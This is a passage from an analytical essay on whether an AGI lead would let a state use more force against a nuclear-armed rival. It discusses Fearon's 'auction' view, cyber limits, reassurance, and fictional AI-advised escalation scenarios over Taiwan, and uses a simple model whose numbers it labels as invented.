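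In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, also thinks cyberattack is where AI could most plausibly outdo people, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. He points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full capabilities. He adds that an AGI would have no reliable way into systems not connected to outside networks. Ukraine may be a poor guide to what a state with an AGI lead could do, but the point about isolated systems still holds. It applies best to nuclear command, which states have the strongest reasons to isolate.

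AI and automation seem to have played only a small part in the May 2025 conflict. India's Harpy drones could attack radars on their own, and people may have used AI to make the fake videos of surrendering leaders. But India's main advantage came from fast, accurate missiles that Pakistan could not stop, so the conflict is much better evidence about precision weapons than about AI. It does suggest how automation might cause trouble, since a stray drone may have hit the Kirana Hills.

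### Why a lead could matter less than it seems

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, makes the most detailed case that nuclear weapons would still protect the weaker side. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He doubts that AGI would do much to help a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one, because a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, even with swarms of AI-guided drones.

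Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea is now quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not managed to make it give up its weapons. He concludes that even huge economic growth from AGI would not give a state the power to conquer a nuclear-armed one.

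He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing every battle can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares becomes at least as important as which has the better army. AGI would make the leading state better at fighting without making it care more about what is at stake.

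Fearon allows one important exception. A state with better AI might seize "marginal territory", which the rival values for nationalist reasons but does not need for its survival. He cites Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The disputed land at Zhenbao, Kargil and Galwan was mostly of this kind, and an AGI lead could make such land easier to take.

Fearon and Weisiger also expect AGI to help defenders more than attackers on the ground. An army has to cross open ground to take territory, and better sensors and more accurate weapons make that deadlier. Weisiger adds that armies learn. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes a priority target for the other, so the leading state would have to keep replacing what it lost.

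These arguments are convincing about conquest, but less so about punishment. Neither nets nor minefields would have stopped the missiles that India fired in May 2025. A leading state that wanted to wreck a rival's air force, navy or arms industry could strike many targets without sending soldiers across the border. Fearon's auction would still limit how many it could hit, but nobody knows at what point the rival would start to bid.

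Weisiger's point about resupply depends on what AI can do for factories. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs production lines and thousands of small decisions involving people and organisations with conflicting interests. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military's ability to absorb AI matters more than the technology. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories too, which would remove much of this delay. If he is right, Weisiger's constraint would matter for a few years at most.

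### Cheaper force in the model

The earlier model shows when lower conventional and political losses from using force would make a difference. In it, the best level of force is *x* = *b*/(*c* + *kL*), where *b* stands for gains, *c* for those losses, and *kL* for nuclear risk. Suppose again that *b* is 10 and *L*, the loss from a nuclear war, is 10,000. Both numbers are invented.

| Situation | *c* | *kL* | Best level of force | Chance of nuclear war |
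|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low nuclear risk, no AGI | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 800 |
| Low nuclear risk, AGI makes force free | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 in 200 |
| High nuclear risk, no AGI | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 in 2,200 |
| High nuclear risk, AGI makes force free | 0 | 9 | 1.1 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Force is free, but the lead frightens the rival | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 in 400 |
| Only half the cost disappears, and the lead frightens the rival | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 in 625 |

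If AGI removes all the ordinary costs, *c* falls from 1 to 0. Where nuclear risk is low (*kL* = 1), as it could be in a border dispute, the best level of force doubles from 5 to 10, and the chance of nuclear war is four times as high. Where nuclear risk is high (*kL* = 9), as it could be in a war over the rival's survival, the best level rises only from 1 to 1.1, because nuclear risk was already nearly all that limited the state's use of force.

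The lead may also change the rival's behaviour. Suppose it frightens the rival enough to double *kL* from 1 to 2. Even if force is free, the best level then falls from 10 back to 5, the same as before AGI. The leading state has paid for an AGI programme but gains no more from the fight than it did before, because the extra nuclear risk cancels out the whole saving. The chance of nuclear war is now 1 in 400, twice what it was before AGI.

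### How a lead could frighten the rival

A rival might be frightened even if its deterrent were safe, because the sensors that find tanks can also look for mobile missile launchers, and a cyberweapon that can disable a power grid might be able to disable a command network. The leading state may know that its advantage is only subnuclear, but the rival has no good way to check. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and argue that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

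A frightened state has several ways to protect its deterrent, and most of them make accidents likelier. Goldstein and Salib describe three:

- The state could let more people launch its weapons, in case a drone kills the president.
- It could build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the launch.
- It could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to set it off, in the hope that the damage to the world's climate would deter everyone.

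The last of these sounds far-fetched. The first has precedents in nuclear planning, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system during the Cold War.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects this kind of behaviour to depend on how secure a state feels. He studies particular military uses of AI rather than AGI, but his argument carries over. A government that trusts its second-strike capability has little reason to hand dangerous decisions to machines, but one that doubts it, such as North Korea's or perhaps Pakistan's, may be more tempted. A leading state that wants to keep *kL* low should therefore want its rival to feel sure of its deterrent. Its military may be uncomfortable with that aim, having just acquired the means to threaten that deterrent.

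In the 1969 crisis, China's small arsenal became more dangerous because its leaders thought they might lose it and put it on alert. An AGI lead could have the same effect even if nobody made a threat.

The rival might also attack before the lead became useful. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the rival's response depends on how large the threat looks to it, even if AGI could never deliver the power it fears. A government that expects to lose its independence may be willing to risk nuclear war to prevent that. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and expect states to consider similar sabotage against AI projects. Pruet and colleagues think the danger depends on how suddenly AI's benefits arrive. If they come gradually, the state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting,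 but waiting looks much worse if a small improvement could suddenly bring a decisive advantage.

Patell and Guest suggest that the leading state could try to calm its rival with public promises, instructions in its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and steps that would make it hard to destroy a rival even if a later government wanted to. They acknowledge that a promise made while the two states are roughly equal may not survive once one of them can break it without losing much, and that a state that finds it can dominate others may begin to want to. The rival's worry would then have been justified, because in the model this change would raise *b*, and doubling *b* would double the best level of force.

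A rival needs less reassurance if it doubts that AGI can bring domination at all or expects to catch up soon, so complete reassurance may be unnecessary. India offered reassurance on a small scale in May 2025 by promising to stop if Pakistan did and by keeping its army out of position for an invasion.

### Costs that AI would leave in place

The model's *c* includes both military and political costs. AGI might make missiles cheap and keep soldiers out of danger, but it would not stop other governments from objecting.

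Vajpayee probably kept his pilots behind the Line of Control at Kargil for diplomatic reasons, and better aircraft would not have changed that. Chinese robots on the ridges of Ladakh would probably have pushed India towards the United States just as Chinese soldiers did.

If military costs make up half of *c* and AGI removes only those, the best level of force at low nuclear risk rises from 5 to about 6.7, well short of 10. If the lead also frightens the rival and doubles *kL*, the best level falls to 4, so the leading state would use less force than it would without AGI. This result depends on the made-up numbers, but it shows that an AGI lead doesn't necessarily let the stronger side press further.

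More accurate weapons might reduce the diplomatic damage, because they would kill fewer civilians. India's precision strikes in 2025 drew much less foreign criticism than an invasion would have. But a state that attacks without risk to itself may get less sympathy, and neighbours who see what its weapons can do may ally against it.

Weisiger doubts that winning battles would bring the leading state what it wanted. The United States had enough firepower in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to remake them. India's strikes in May 2025 also won few visible concessions from Pakistan. Weisiger also doubts that AI could simply talk people out of resisting, since nobody has a perfect message that makes people act against their most important interests. People who suspected that friendly messages came from an enemy's AI might resist harder.

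Using force with few losses has a further drawback, which follows from Fearon's auction. If the outcome depends on which side will run more risk, an attack is useful partly because it shows how much the attacker is willing to suffer. A drone attack shows very little of that, perhaps even less than India's standoff strikes did. AGI could reduce both the attacker's losses and the persuasive effect of force, so *b* might fall along with *c*.

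### Speed and control over escalation

Jervis and Schelling thought wars might escalate because nobody could fully control them. Johnson argues that AI would make this worse by leaving less time to think, adding to the confusion of battle and creating new ways to misread the other side. He illustrates this with two fictional wars over Taiwan in 2030.

In the first, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese unmanned vessel and sinks it at 6.30 am. The United States and China have both rushed out AI systems that advise their leaders. The American system detects Chinese missile launchers moving and recommends a show of force, so Washington sends a bomber. The Chinese system warns that an American attack may be coming and recommends a conventional strike on bases such as Guam. At 7.55 am the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. People approve each major step, but only 85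 minutes have passed since the collision. Afterwards nobody can fully reconstruct why the two systems gave that advice.

In the second, a swarm of Chinese drones, out of contact with its commanders and low on power, attacks an American aircraft carrier without a human decision. The United States bombs a naval base that houses China's missile submarines, and China takes this as an attack on its deterrent. It strikes American bases and then sets off a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near Hawaii, to send a warning and damage electronics.

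These are stories, as Johnson says himself, and he chose every step. They show that such a chain of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is. They also involve two sides with similar AI, rather than one side with an AGI lead. Still, the speed of the first scenario is worrying compared with a real crisis. On 10 May 2025, India and Pakistan took more than six hours to get from the first hotline call to a ceasefire. The war in Johnson's scenario goes nuclear in far less time than India took to return that call.

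If only one side had an AGI lead, that side could slow down, since it would be winning. The weaker side might fear losing so quickly that it would have no time to decide whether to use its nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this fear could push states to fire them as soon as they detect an incoming attack, or to authorize local commanders in advance to use them. He also argues that war plans have long allowed for conventional defeat, and that even a rapid defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence. He is less confident where nuclear and conventional forces share the same command systems, because an attack on one would then threaten the other.

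But speed might also make a war safer. In Schram's model, lopsided fights are safer because they end sooner. With the same values as before, if AGI raised the stronger side's chance of winning from 90 to 99 per cent, the risk of nuclear war would fall from about 3.5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. If fighting at machine speed also made accidents ten times as frequent while it lasted, however, the risk would go back up to nearly 4 per cent. Schram and Johnson may both be right, and the result would depend on whether AI shortens wars more than it raises the rate of accidents. Even if it does, speed would make only limited wars safer, not a war that threatened the rival's survival.

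Overconfidence is also a danger for the leading state. Horowitz says people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about the right amount. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft because they trusted a system for telling friend from foe too much. A government that had just gained an AGI lead would be in the early stage of this pattern, with systems that nobody had tried in a war against a nuclear power. Fearon thinks hidden cyberattacks would add to the uncertainty, because commanders could not tell whether a failure was their own fault or the enemy's work. If both sides worried about this, it might discourage them from attacking.

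### A lead much larger than before, or much shorter

The four fights may be a poor guide to an AGI lead because the stronger sides in them were not very far ahead, especially where they fought. No state with an advantage as large as the coalition's over Iraq in 1991 has fought a nuclear-armed rival directly.

Past fights therefore give no direct evidence about what the stronger side would do if fighting brought it almost no ordinary losses. It always had some other reason to stop, so it is hard to tell how much fear of nuclear weapons alone would have restrained it. An AGI lead would come much closer to testing that. If the rival's deterrent held back a state that could win every battle with almost no losses, that would support Waltz and Jervis much more strongly than any of the four fights can.

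The lead could also be too short to use. Pruet and colleagues write that only a few countries produce the most advanced AI models, but that many groups are not far behind them.

If the rival were only three months behind, it would often have comparable AI before the leading state had turned its own into weapons. Armies do very little in three months. The Soviet build-up in the Far East, for example, took most of a decade. Software is the main exception, because a state could use better hacking tools within days. This is another reason to expect cyberattack to be the first practical use of a lead.

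Some people think that once AI can do most AI research, the leading state will improve faster than anyone else, and even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine". Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner of such a race could dominate the others. If it could not, the others might eventually catch up. Rendall and colleagues note that spies could also steal the advantage soon after it appeared.

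A government that expected its lead to last only six months might be tempted to attack while it still could, even over a dispute it would otherwise have left alone. Its rival would want to avoid a fight until it caught up. Patell and Guest see some hope in this, because promises of restraint would have to last only until the rival caught up. But each side would have to guess how long the lead would last, and their guesses might differ widely.
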